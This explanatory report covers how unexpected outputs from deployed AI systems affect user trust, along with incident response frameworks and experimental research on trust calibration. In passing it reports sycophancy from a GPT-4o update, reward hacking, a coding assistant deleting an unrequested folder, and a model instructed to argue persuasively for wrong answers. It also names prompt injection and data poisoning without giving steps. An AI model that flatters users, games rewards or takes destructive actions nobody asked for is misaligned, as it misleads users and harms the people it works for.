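# Unexpected outputs from deployed AI systems: how they erode user trust and how incident response limits the damage

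## What counts as an unexpected output, and where it can arise

An unexpected output is an answer or action by a deployed AI system that departs from what its maker intended and its users had reason to expect. Examples include a shop's chatbot quoting a refund rule the shop does not have and a coding assistant deleting a folder nobody asked it to touch. Companies that ship AI products have to handle such failures much as they handle outages and break-ins, by noticing the failure, limiting the harm, finding the cause, telling the people affected and trying to prevent a recurrence. This work is called incident response, and engineers developed it for ordinary computer systems well before today's AI products appeared. How well a company does it may affect whether people keep trusting and using the product.

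### The path of a request

Most current AI products combine a lot of ordinary software with a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Suppose a customer asks a clothing shop's app whether they can return a jacket they bought five weeks ago, and the shop accepts returns for sixty days, so the right answer is yes.

The app first assembles the text that the model will read. This text begins with the system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the operator (here, the shop). An error there tends to affect every conversation at once. For example, if someone leaves in a line from last winter's clearance sale, the assistant may tell every customer that all purchases are final. Next, the app searches the shop's documents for passages about returns and adds them to the text, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation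 (RAG). If the search brings up last year's policy, the customer gets a confident answer with the wrong number, perhaps with a supporting link. Many products also store notes about each user between conversations. A false note usually affects only one person, but it persists across that person's chats.

All this text then goes to the trained model. Training has already fixed the model's internal numbers, and a fault in them causes a recurring error, such as inventing a plausible deadline when the documents give none. The model runs on servers, often many at once. Faults there mostly cause slowness or an error message, but subtler ones can garble words or make answers worse for only some users. An output filter then checks the answer for forbidden content. The customer may get a refusal to a harmless question about a jacket if the filter is too strict, or see abusive text if it fails. Finally,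 the application displays the answer or acts on it, and a bug here may show one customer another's order or issue the same refund twice.

### Three sources of the same wrong answer

Someone can deliberately introduce a fault into these layers. An attacker may poison the product's output by planting text in its training data, its memory or a document it will retrieve. The attacker may also use prompt injection, which gets the model to treat text from a stranger or a web page as an instruction. The *AI Incident Response Framework* (2026), from an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), has separate playbooks (step-by-step plans for responders) for poisoned training data, injected prompts, injected memories and poisoned retrieval documents. In November, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) released a draft vocabulary that classifies attacks on AI partly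 by the stage of the system's life at which they occur.

Training can go wrong even without an attacker. Developers reward a model for answers that score well with human raters or automatic tests, and the model learns whatever raises the score, which may differ from what the developers intended. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after this sort of problem led the model to flatter users.

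Changes to engineering or settings can also cause unexpected outputs, even if the model itself stays the same. Examples include a new system prompt, a rebuilt search index, a different chip, or a filter with a lower threshold. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages after a code update brought old instructions back into use.

*AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) reports a 2021 analysis of 169 AI incidents from 1988 to 2021, 95% of which involved no attacker. That figure may understate the role of attackers today, because it comes from cases that reached the public media, where a hidden attack could easily pass for a malfunction, and it predates the chatbots and agents that routinely read untrusted web pages.

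Suppose the shop's assistant wrongly tells a customer that returns close after thirty days. An outsider may have planted a page with that number, the model may have learned in training to guess when it should say it doesn't know, or an engineer may have pointed the search at last year's folder. The customer sees the same sentence in each case. The customer cannot see the system prompt, the retrieved documents or, often, the model version, and the company can change any of them overnight. Asking again reveals little, because models usually choose their words partly at random, so a second answer may differ even if nothing has changed. If the customer asks the assistant why it made the mistake, the explanation is also generated text and need not reflect what happened on the servers.

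Company staff have logs, but they do not always know at once which team should handle a problem. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) examined incidents at Microsoft and found that many of those in generative AI services had to move from one team to another, and that incidents with the same root cause could need different types of fixes.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

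Because users can't see what caused an unexpected output, they have to decide what to do with an answer based largely on their general opinion of the product. Trust is a user's belief that a system will perform well and honestly, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is what the user does with the output, such as following it, checking it or ignoring it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted decisions, likewise describes trust as subjective perception and reliance as observable behaviour.

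The distinction between trusting a machine and using it is older than today's chatbots. Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, which drew on research into autopilots, ship navigation and factory controls, defines trust as an attitude based on beliefs about the machine. This attitude influences whether people intend to use the machine, but they act on that intention only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still not use it, because there is no time to switch it on or because doing so takes more effort than it saves.

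Whether people use a source does not always depend on how much they trust it. For *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight graduate students in computer science while the students compared human and AI explanations of electrical engineering problems. One student called AI "terrible at math" but used it anyway, explaining, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option". Another trusted the teaching assistants' knowledge but avoided asking them because the student did not want to bother them.

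Pal and colleagues' eight interviews show that trust and reliance can diverge, but not how often this happens, and they relied on students' own accounts of their habits rather than records of what they did. Pal and colleagues suggest that trust and reliance are quite separate, which goes further than this evidence supports. Lee and See reviewed a much larger literature and concluded that people tend to rely on automation they trust, although trust doesn't fully determine reliance. A company therefore can't take steady usage after a failure as proof that users still trust its product.

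Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable the system is. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's abilities overtrust. One of their examples is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its crew did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. When trust falls short of the system's abilities, they call it distrust, as with paper mill operators who rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. They also ask whether a person's trust applies to a particular function or to the whole machine. A chatbot user who sees only the finished answer can't easily tell a bad search index from a bad model, and may well trust the whole product less.

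*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes a stricter test from the automation literature, in which the system's trustworthiness must cause the user's trust. Someone who trusts a reliable assistant because it sounds friendly has the right level of trust only by luck. If an update makes the assistant less accurate but keeps its friendly tone, that person will probably trust it as much as before.

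Measurement is a weak point in research on trust in AI. Researchers often count how many of an AI's suggestions people follow, and *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* notes that they use this count to measure both calibrated trust and appropriate reliance. Suppose a system gives ten answers, eight right and two wrong, and a user follows eight of them. The user's rate of agreement then matches the system's 80% accuracy. But the eight may include both wrong answers, in which case the user has rejected two right answers and acted on both wrong ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* makes the related point that agreement alone does not reveal whether people agreed with correct or incorrect suggestions.

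### When an unexpected output becomes an incident

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's failure, misuse or compromise causes harm or could soon cause it. Many unexpected outputs don't meet this definition. For example, a chatbot that switches to Portuguese for one sentence is usually harmless. An incident can also occur without any unexpected output, as when someone steals a model.

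On May 14, 2026, NIST held a workshop on managing AI incidents, partly to find gaps in existing guidance. More than 400 people took part, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). (NIST's autumn documents use "SI", for super intelligence, where the workshop used "AI".) Raunak and Cihon proposed two categories in a short session before the keynote (*AI Incident Management*, 2026).

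The first category, AI under attack, covers events in which an adversary compromises the security of an AI system, such as prompt injection, data poisoning and model theft. The second, misuse or malfunction, covers harm from the development, use or failure of an AI system when nobody has compromised its security. The malfunctions Raunak and Cihon list include hallucinations (fluent statements with no basis in fact), sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task). Manipulated outputs therefore mostly belong to the first category, while side effects of training and botched settings changes belong to the second. Misuse differs slightly because the user gets the output he wanted, as when a model gives a criminal working instructions.

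The working definitions count an attack if it "actually or imminently jeopardizes" a system, which includes near misses, but they count a malfunction only once it has caused harm. If a medical chatbot recommended a dangerous dose and a pharmacist caught it, the error would fit neither definition, even though a company would want to learn from it.

The categories are also hard to separate. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, McGregor (2026) drew on the AI Incident Database, a public collection he launched, to argue that misuse becomes a security matter once a product has guardrails, because anyone who gets a hosted model to serve a request it is supposed to refuse has got past a defence. His example of a security incident was Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that users goaded into racist posts in 2016. Someone who saw only the posts could just as reasonably have called the incident a malfunction.

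### The response cycle, and why a fluent error strains it

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current US guidance, which practitioners know as SP 800-61r3. The 2012 edition described incident response as a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and a review that fed back into preparation. That suited a time when incidents were fairly rare and a team could usually resolve one in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so the new edition organizes the work into six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect cover ongoing preparation, which includes setting policy, understanding risks and putting safeguards in place. Detect, Respond and Recover cover the response itself. Lessons feed back into all six functions as soon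 as anyone learns them.

In one of the guide's examples, an attacker floods a service with so many connection requests that legitimate users cannot get in. Monitoring tools alert staff, who check that the attack is real, declare an incident, estimate its scope, block the hostile traffic and restore the service. The incident is clearly over when the service works again.

The shop assistant's thirty-day answer may not count as an incident under the guide. Nelson and colleagues adopt a legal definition, which requires that someone endanger information or systems "without lawful authority", or that there be a breach of law or of security and usage policies. That definition covers a planted page but generally not a fault learned in training, since nobody broke in to cause it. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, likewise told the workshop that the guidance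 is for cybersecurity incidents.

Wrong answers are also harder to detect. Detection in the guide relies on software that searches logs for suspicious activity and departures from the normal pattern, with the warning that "Anomalies may have benign or malicious foundations". A fluent wrong answer may produce no anomaly, because the server still replies on time, the text is well formed and the log records a success. To catch the error, a monitor would need to compare the answer with the shop's real policy.

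The Microsoft data partly fit this picture. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* found that people rather than automatic monitors detected 38.3% of incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other services. Only 14.5% of the generative AI incidents were invalid inference, meaning that the model's output was wrong; the rest were degraded performance and failed deployments. So wrong answers cannot explain the whole gap. The true share of invalid inference may be higher, though, because recorded incidents leave out wrong answers that nobody noticed.

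A company can count failed connections during an outage, but it cannot easily count customers who believed a wrong deadline and never complained. An outage also stops the service by itself, while an assistant that gives wrong answers keeps giving them until somebody intervenes. In an abstract in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026), Robert Saul, who manages a customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, warned of "silent drift in model behavior" that may not set off conventional alerts. Saul wrote that responders may have to choose between stopping an agent halfway through a task, going back to an earlier model and cutting off a document store that other systems depend on. Kyriakos Lambros of the security firm Zenity added that investigations fail unless the company has captured beforehand what it needs to reproduce the problem.

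Both men nonetheless hold that the ordinary cycle still applies and needs adapting rather than replacing. They work for companies that sell security or cloud services, and their abstracts offer arguments without measurements, but their position seems sensible because someone still has to notice, contain and repair the problem. In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) built on the existing guide, SP 800-61. It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though its voluntary practices may also apply to those that deploy them. In November, NIST listed an update of SP 800-61 as future work.

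## How a wrong answer changes a user's trust

If the clothing shop's customer learns that returns stay open for sixty days, not thirty, they have a reason to doubt the assistant's next answer. How much they should doubt it depends on how often the assistant is right, which they can only estimate from experience. In experiments, people sometimes lose more trust after an error than the error justifies. They may also keep trusting a system that is always wrong if they never discover its errors.

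### Algorithm aversion

In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published experiments in which people chose between an algorithm's forecasts and a human's. Participants who first watched the algorithm make forecasts, including some bad ones, lost confidence in it and became much less likely to choose it, even when it had done better than the human overall. Dietvorst and colleagues called this algorithm aversion. People may react this way because they expect a machine to be nearly perfect, or because they think a machine, unlike a person, won't learn from its mistakes.

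If people do think that way, they should react less harshly when they believe the machine can learn. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) argue that errors can even increase trust in an algorithm when people see them as something it can learn from. With a chatbot, that belief is often mistaken, because correcting the chatbot in a conversation usually doesn't change the trained model, and the next customer may get the same wrong answer.

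The 2015 experiments concern what happens after people see an algorithm err, as Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation*. Writers often cite the experiments as evidence that people dislike algorithms in general. *Algorithm appreciation* argues that people prefer algorithmic to human judgment. Both findings can be true if people start out favouring the algorithm and turn away from it after seeing it fail.

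Users' reactions also depend on how large the error is and how accurate the alternative is. In two experiments, *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* (2022) found that people stopped avoiding the AI forecaster when its error was small or when the human forecaster's error was large.

A visible error can reduce trust in a person as well as in a machine, even if it does no harm. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, gave 157 people a simulated course-planning session with a human advisor. In some sessions the advisor failed to spot an invalid course, and the advisor or an AI assistant then caught the problem. Although every participant ended up with a valid schedule, participants trusted the advisor less after a mistake and were less willing to come back. They did not trust the AI more for making corrections.

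### What one error does to a belief

Some loss of trust is just learning. A simple model from probability theory gives a baseline for how large that loss should be. Suppose a new user knows nothing about an assistant and considers every level of reliability from 0% to 100% equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. Suppose also that each answer is right or wrong independently of the others, and that the user always finds out which. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, then gives the chance that the next answer will be right:

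expected reliability = (correct answers + 1) / (all answers + 2)

After two correct answers, the user expects a 3/4, or 75%, chance that the next one will be correct. One error lowers this to 3/5, or 60%. For a user who has seen 20 correct answers, one error lowers it from 21/22, or about 95%, to 21/23, or about 91%. The same mistake lowers the new user's expectation by 15 percentage points and the experienced user's by about 4. Both reactions are fair, because one wrong answer is a large part of the evidence for a user who has seen only three.

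The model also predicts that the new user needs three more correct answers to return to 75%, and that the experienced user needs 21 more to return to their earlier level, because such a high expectation requires a long run of correct answers. Someone who has seen an error will always expect slightly lower accuracy than someone who has seen the same number of answers without one, but the gap shrinks to about one percentage point after 100 answers.

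Real users seem to revise their expectations as they go, though they don't do this arithmetic. *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations* used computational modelling to study how people respond to an AI's advice in an experiment on spotting deepfakes. Participants' trust was based on what they expected the AI to be able to do, and it influenced how willing they were to agree with the AI. This supports the general idea of updating, but not this particular formula.

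Experiments can test the model's prediction that the order of right and wrong answers doesn't affect a user's final level of trust. Only the totals enter the formula, so thirteen correct answers and one error give 87.5% whether the error comes first or last.

### Early and late errors

The order in which real people see correct and wrong answers affects their trust, although experiments disagree about how. *When Algorithms Err* (Kim, Yang and Zhang, 2023) reports two experiments on how people rely on a predictive algorithm after it makes a substantial error. When the error came soon after participants started using the algorithm, their reliance on it fell sharply and stayed lower. When it came after extended use, their reliance fell less and only temporarily. In an article from Indiana University's Kelley School of Business, the researchers add that trust after an early error "never fully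 recovered to the level of no error". Participants who saw a late error tended to treat it as a fluke.

The counting model predicts the smaller drop after a late error. It does not predict the quick recovery, since an experienced user should need many more correct answers to regain such a high expectation. People may explain away an error that conflicts with an impression they have already formed, but take an error as typical when they have no impression yet.

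Timing had no significant effect when participants had more control over how to use the algorithm's predictions. Kim, Yang and Zhang suggest that an AI product could give users more control when its answer is uncertain, for example by showing several credible sources instead of one confident answer. They apply their findings to Google's chatbot Bard, which made a factual error in its first advertisement in February 2023. Google's parent company lost $100 billion of market value in a day after the error. That loss is weak evidence about users' trust, because investors were judging the company's prospects rather than whether to rely on Bard's answers.

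Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024) also found that trust fell significantly after both early and late errors, in an experiment where 208 participants judged 14 legal cases, each before and after receiving algorithmic advice. In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) tested whether people would rely on an AI more appropriately if they first examined its performance critically in a debugging exercise. Their 234 participants relied on it less instead, possibly because they had seen its weaknesses early on.

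Følstad, Law and van As (2024) found nearly the reverse of the Indiana result in an experiment reported in *Conversational Breakdown in a Customer Service Chatbot*. They asked 257 people in the UK to complete three tasks with a fictitious bank's customer service chatbot, such as reporting an unknown transaction or asking about loan rates. The chatbot handled every task smoothly for some participants and failed at the first, second or third task for the rest. When it failed, it misunderstood the request, asked the person to rephrase it, and finally said it could not help. After each task, participants rated their trust in the chatbot for that task, and at the end they rated their trust in it for customer service generally.

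Trust for the failed task fell to about 1, the lowest point on a seven-point scale. If the chatbot then completed the next task, trust for that task returned to between 5 and 6.1, which Følstad and colleagues call a bounce-back effect. Overall trust recovered less fully, and it was lower when the failure came later. The table compares their averages with two versions of the belief model. The last column assumes, for illustration, that each new task halves the weight of the tasks before it.

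| When the chatbot failed | Overall trust, high-stakes tasks (1–7) | Overall trust, low-stakes tasks (1–7) | Expected reliability, all tasks count equally | Expected reliability, recent tasks count more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 5.1 | 5.3 | 80% | 73% |
| First task | 4.3 | 4.4 | 60% | 67% |
| Second task | 3.8 | 3.9 | 60% | 60% |
| Third task | 3.3 | 3.7 | 60% | 47% |

Everyone who met a failure also saw two successes, so weighting every task equally gives the same 60% whenever the failure came. Giving recent tasks more weight puts the groups in the right order. Følstad and colleagues suggest that a recent failure is easier to remember, and that an early one leaves more time for later successes to repair trust. Their experiment cannot separate these explanations, because the people whose failure came last filled in the final questionnaire right after it. If memory is the main cause,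 overall trust might recover with time alone, but the experiment ended with that questionnaire.

The chatbot results and the Indiana results conflict less than they seem to. In *When Algorithms Err*, a late error came after long use, and the experiments tracked what people did afterwards. The bank's customers had only three tasks, so even the last failure came early in their use of the chatbot, and they gave their ratings within minutes. A recent failure may well lower trust most in the short term, while a failure at the start lowers it for longest. Checking this would require following users of one product for months.

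### Severe errors, tactless errors and suspected dishonesty

The counting model weights all errors equally, although users clearly react to some more strongly than others. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025), 364 people each went through 14 images with an AI classifier, imagining themselves as either military operators looking for security risks or social media moderators protecting children. The classifier made at most one mistake, at the beginning, at the end or at a random point. The mistake was always a false alarm, meaning it flagged something harmless. A separate group of 117 people had judged beforehand which false alarms were severe.

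Average trust was 3.03 out of 5 with severe errors and 3.27 with mild ones. It was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe error came last, compared with 3.35 when a mild error came last. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." Participants in the social media setting were more forgiving, especially of an early error. One said the classifier went "from bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool" as it got the later images right.

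These effects are fairly small. Individual groups differed significantly only in the military setting, where people who saw a severe error last gave ratings about 0.85 points lower than people who saw no error. When Freel and colleagues left out participants who saw no error, severity and timing each still had a significant effect, but the evidence that they interacted was weaker (p = 0.08). Participants also only imagined the stakes, and they might have reacted differently to a classifier that missed a real threat than to one that raised a false alarm.

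Følstad and colleagues, by contrast, found that it made no significant difference whether the bank's chatbot failed at a high-stakes or a low-stakes task. This may be because they varied the importance of the task but kept the failure the same. Their chatbot admitted that it could not help, which is annoying but leaves the customer free to phone the bank. A false answer about an unknown transaction could have cost the customer money. The tasks were also not the participants' own, which Følstad and colleagues suggest may have hidden an effect.

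Even someone who only wants to use a tool sensibly has reason to care how severe its mistakes are. Suppose a user expects one wrong answer in twenty. Following the assistant would then cost them an average of ten cents per answer if each mistake costs $2, but $100 per answer if each costs $2,000. The same user can sensibly follow the assistant's gift suggestions and check everything it writes about taxes, even if they think it is right equally often about both.

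An error on one kind of task may also be weak evidence about how a system will do on another. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes AI's abilities as a jagged frontier, because systems fail at some tasks people find easy and succeed at some they find hard. A person who can't add up a bill probably can't do calculus, but that inference is much less safe with an AI system. A user who abandons a product after a silly mistake may therefore be giving up something useful.

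People also distinguish between an AI's technical errors and its social errors. *Off the Mark* (Mueller, Kuester and von Janda, 2022) reports four studies of how consumers respond to each. In a technical error, the AI fails at its task, as when a scheduling system offers patients the wrong appointment times. In a social error, the output may be correct as a calculation but breaks a social norm. One of the paper's examples is Uber's pricing algorithm, which raised fares in 2017 when demand jumped because people were trying to escape terrorist attacks.

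Consumers reacted negatively to severe errors of both types, but when the errors were minor, they reacted significantly less negatively to social ones. Mueller and colleagues' explanation is that people expect a machine to calculate well but not to be tactful, so a minor lapse in tact does not contradict what they thought it was good at. At least the first two studies asked people to react to descriptions of errors, and people whom a chatbot has actually insulted may be less tolerant. Mueller and colleagues also warn that minor social errors could foster the stigmatization of minorities, yet a company that ranked errors by how much they reduce trust would put these near the bottom.

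A single error can do far more damage if it makes the user suspect dishonesty. Suppose the shop's customer thinks there is a 5% chance that the shop has rigged its assistant to discourage returns. Suppose also that an honest assistant understates the deadline in 5% of its answers about returns, and a rigged one in 80%. After one understated deadline, the customer's suspicion should rise from 5% to about 46%, by Bayes' rule. Earlier correct answers about sizes and delivery dates would hardly reduce that suspicion, because a rigged assistant would get those right too.

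Users are not good at telling honest errors from deliberate deception. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students discuss questions with a language model, which in one condition was told to argue for wrong answers. Afterwards the students rated, on seven-point scales, how likely it was that the model's false statements were honest errors (5.7) and how likely it was that someone had told it to mislead them (5.9). They knew that the assistant was unreliable but not why. Customers are in the same position when they can't tell whether a wrong answer came from a planted document or a badly configured search.

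### What users report about themselves

Outside the laboratory, users report very different reactions to wrong answers. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, between December 2024 and January 2025. Of the 187 who had used a language model, 49% said that hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20% reported a minor loss and 31% a significant one.

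The 49% whose trust stayed the same had not necessarily forgiven an error. Only 68% of users said they had experienced a hallucination, so some of the 49% may have had nothing to react to. Others had little trust to lose, like the respondent who had been "very skeptical from the beginning". Some of the rest adjusted their trust to the task. One said, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", but put the figure at 70–80% when the answer had to be correct. About 11% described adapting their trust in this way.

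Some of the people who reported a significant loss of trust may never have caught their chatbot in an error. Ryser and colleagues think that a few respondents lost trust when they read the survey's example of a hallucination. "Now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure," wrote one. Another had relied on a chatbot to summarise a lot of texts and wondered about giving it up. These respondents learned from the example that fluent text could be false, and they reconsidered everything they had accepted before, even though the example contained no new information about those summaries.

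Ryser and colleagues recruited survey respondents through their university, LinkedIn and email, so the respondents probably knew more about AI than most users, and 82% had already heard of hallucinations. The respondents also described changes in their trust from memory. The percentages are therefore useful mainly as a sign that the same type of failure can leave one user unaffected and make another think about quitting.

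### Wrong answers that cost no trust

Most experiments on lost trust make the error obvious. The bank's chatbot acknowledged its failure, and Freel and colleagues' participants could check the answer against the picture. In ordinary use, people often ask a chatbot about things they don't know, so they may have no way to recognise a wrong answer. Jones and colleagues designed their four experiments to find out what happens in that situation.

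In the first experiment, 123 students answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. They then discussed five of the questions, for up to five minutes each, with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which was instructed to argue as persuasively as it could for an assigned answer. In the first four conversations, the model's answer was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the student's group. In the fifth, the model always disagreed with the student, and Jones and colleagues recorded whether the student switched to its answer.

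These students learned the correct answer after every conversation. In the fifth conversation, they adopted the assistant's answer 95% of the time if it had always been right, 80% if it had been right half the time and 61% if it had always been wrong. They were learning from its record, but not nearly enough, since four errors in four answers would lower expected reliability to 17% in the counting model. Students rated the always-wrong assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet most still took its advice. They were least sure of their own answers to the final questions, which probably made them easier to sway.

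The second experiment was the same except that its 128 students never learned the correct answers. The assistant's record then made no difference. Students adopted its answer 90% of the time if it had always been right and 89% of the time if it had always been wrong.

The third experiment addressed two weaknesses in this comparison. It randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not, and ended with a question that each student had already answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%. On that question, the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. Some groups saw only a one-line hint. Among students who had a conversation and received feedback, 67% gave in to an assistant with a perfect record and 21% to one that had been wrong four times out of four. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be chance and doesn't show that being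 wrong makes an assistant more persuasive. Still, nearly half the students who talked to the always-wrong assistant without feedback gave up a correct answer they had been confident about. Jones and colleagues estimate that only about 3% would have switched by chance.

The students without feedback had noticed at least some of the errors. During the first four conversations of the second experiment, when the assistant disagreed with them, they accepted its answer 83% of the time if it was always right and 53% of the time if it was always wrong. Afterwards, they also judged that the always-right assistant had made fewer incorrect statements. But this did not make them more careful in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students felt sure enough to keep their own answer, but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

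The counting model helps explain why feedback matters so much, because users can only count the errors they know about. A user who accepts four wrong answers as correct would raise their expectation of a correct answer from 50% to 83%. In the experiments, reliance without feedback mostly stayed level instead of climbing, perhaps because it was already high. In the fourth experiment, 263 adults took advice from either GPT-5 or another participant. Nobody told them which, though nearly everyone who talked to the model guessed that it was an AI. When the advisor disagreed in the first conversation, they adopted GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and a person's answer 50% of the time. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and falls only when people learn of errors. The uniform prior's starting expectation of 50% is therefore too low for many real users.

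These figures may overstate the problem. The participants earned nothing for being right, and the model was trying to persuade them, while a typical chatbot error is an accident. Five short conversations in one sitting also differ greatly from months of use, in which people learn about errors from colleagues, news stories and their own failed plans. But that feedback is patchy and can be slow. A programmer whose coding assistant has deleted a folder knows within minutes, while someone who followed poor pension advice may not find out for twenty years, and may then blame the markets instead of the advice.

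### Justified correction and damage

A failure reduces a user's trust in a product only if the user learns of it. The user may notice it directly or hear about it from someone else, as some of Ryser and colleagues' respondents did. The loss of trust is therefore a poor measure of how serious a failure was. A chatbot that openly fails to understand a question can lose more trust than one that confidently tells a thousand people the wrong dose of a medicine, if those people never learn of the error.

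A fall in trust is justified, and not worth preventing, when it leaves trust better calibrated. Suppose a user expects an assistant to be right 95% of the time and it is really right 80% of the time. If an error lowers that expectation to 91%, the user's trust is more accurate but still too high. The students who became harder to persuade after learning of four straight errors were also correcting their trust, and most of them should have lowered it further.

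A wrong answer damages trust when it leads people to trust the system less than it deserves or to turn to something worse. The standard example is the participants in the 2015 experiments who rejected the better forecaster. A wrong answer can also cause distrust that spreads to unrelated products or outlasts the fault. If the shop repairs its search index, the thirty-day answer is no longer good evidence about the assistant. But the customer can't see the repair, and may reasonably stay wary until the shop gives some reason to believe in it. Researchers have tested apologies and corrections for this purpose, with mixed results.

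To tell whether a failure damaged users' trust or corrected it, a company has to know how reliable its product was before and after the failure, and what users turned to instead. A satisfaction score doesn't measure any of these. If a company announces an error that few customers had noticed, trust will probably fall, but part of that fall comes from customers learning what the company already knew.

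## Measuring the loss of trust in a product people use

After a bad failure, a company will want to know how many users it has lost, and how many have stayed but now believe less of what the product tells them. Outside the laboratory, it usually can't choose at random who sees a failure, so it has to work this out from surveys, complaints and usage records. Outsiders such as journalists and regulators have less evidence, because the company holds most of the useful records. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with companies' filings to the US securities regulator and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

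### What each measure misses

The most direct method is to survey users before and after the incident, using the same question about how much they trust the product. A company that starts asking only afterwards has nothing to compare the answers with. Even a regular survey can mislead, because people who have left rarely fill it in. Suppose 80 of a product's 100 users rate their trust at 5 out of 7 and the other 20 rate it at 2, for an average of 4.4. If a failure drives away those 20 and lowers everyone else's rating to 4.7, average trust appears to rise. A company can avoid this error by following the same people over time, including those who quit.

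Complaints arrive faster than survey results, but they come only from people who noticed the error and thought it worth reporting. They also depend on publicity, since a news story can prompt people to report mistakes they saw months earlier. App store ratings have the further problem that an average over many years barely moves. If an app has 100,000 ratings averaging 4.6 stars, 2,000 new one-star ratings lower the average only to about 4.5, so recent ratings are much more informative.

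Cancellations show that someone was unhappy enough to stop paying, but most users of consumer chatbots don't pay. OpenAI, in *Accelerating the next phase AI*, reported more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users and over 50 million subscribers, so cancellations provide no information about roughly 94% of users. Public announcements of cancellation, like those about Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code, are even weaker evidence because nobody outside the company can tell how many people followed through. Subscribers also cancel because of price or because a rival has released something better.

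Counting return visits covers free users too. But a user may return every day while believing much less of what the assistant says, or stay away because the server is slow rather than because an answer was wrong.

The measure closest to reliance is how often people check or override an answer. A company can log how often users open a cited source, undo an agent's change, rewrite a draft or ask for a human. These logs don't record checking done elsewhere, such as a phone call to the shop. Surveys can cover some of that checking, though people may overstate how careful they are. *Survey Questions*, from Google's DORA research programme on software teams, includes a question about how much effort people put into "critically evaluating an AI's response for accuracy".

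Overrides also become more common when answers get worse, even if trust stays the same. To distinguish lost trust from worse answers, a company can have staff grade a sample of answers and then count overrides of correct and wrong answers separately. Suppose users overrode 5% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones before an incident, and 15% and 45% afterwards. They now catch slightly more of the errors, but they reject correct answers three times as often. A single override or agreement rate would not show this difference. The grading is expensive, and it works only where staff can establish the right answer.

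### More use and more distrust

Use of a product can rise for years even as surveys show declining trust in it. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys developers annually. Its *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share who used AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. Yet between 2024 and 2025, the share with a positive view of the tools fell from 72% to 60%. The Letter Two's *Developer Confidence in AI Is Dropping, Even as Use Rises* (2025) reports that the share who distrusted the accuracy of AI output rose from 31% to 46% over the same year. In a separate 2025 survey of 1,095 developers who work with Solidity, a language for blockchain programs, 88% used AI tools at least monthly and 45% expressed distrust in the output.

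Stack Overflow changed the question in its *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), so no figure from that edition is comparable to the 46%. In the new version, 14,304 people chose the statement that best described their trust in AI output at work. The largest group, 48%, trust it when they can easily verify it. Another 16% trust it only for low-risk tasks, 16% for many tasks but not important decisions, and 7% for many tasks including important decisions, while 12% do not trust it for most work tasks.

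Stack Overflow adds up everyone who expressed some trust to get 87%, which it calls a huge increase from 31% the year before. The two figures aren't comparable, because a developer who distrusted the accuracy of AI tools in 2025 could, without changing their mind, say in 2026 that they trust output they can easily verify. For the same reason, the 46% who expressed distrust in 2025 can't be compared with the 12% in 2026. The 2025 trust figure is also uncertain, since ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) quotes both 29% and 33% from Stack Overflow as the share who trusted AI accuracy that year.

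General attitudes are easier to compare, and they changed little. About 62% of respondents had a favourable view of AI tools in 2026, up from 60%, while the unfavourable share rose from 20% to 21.5%. Changes this small could reflect differences in who answered rather than changes in opinion. As Our World in Data points out, respondents choose to take part, so they aren't a random sample of developers, and their number fell from over 49,000 in 2025 to about 31,000 in 2026.

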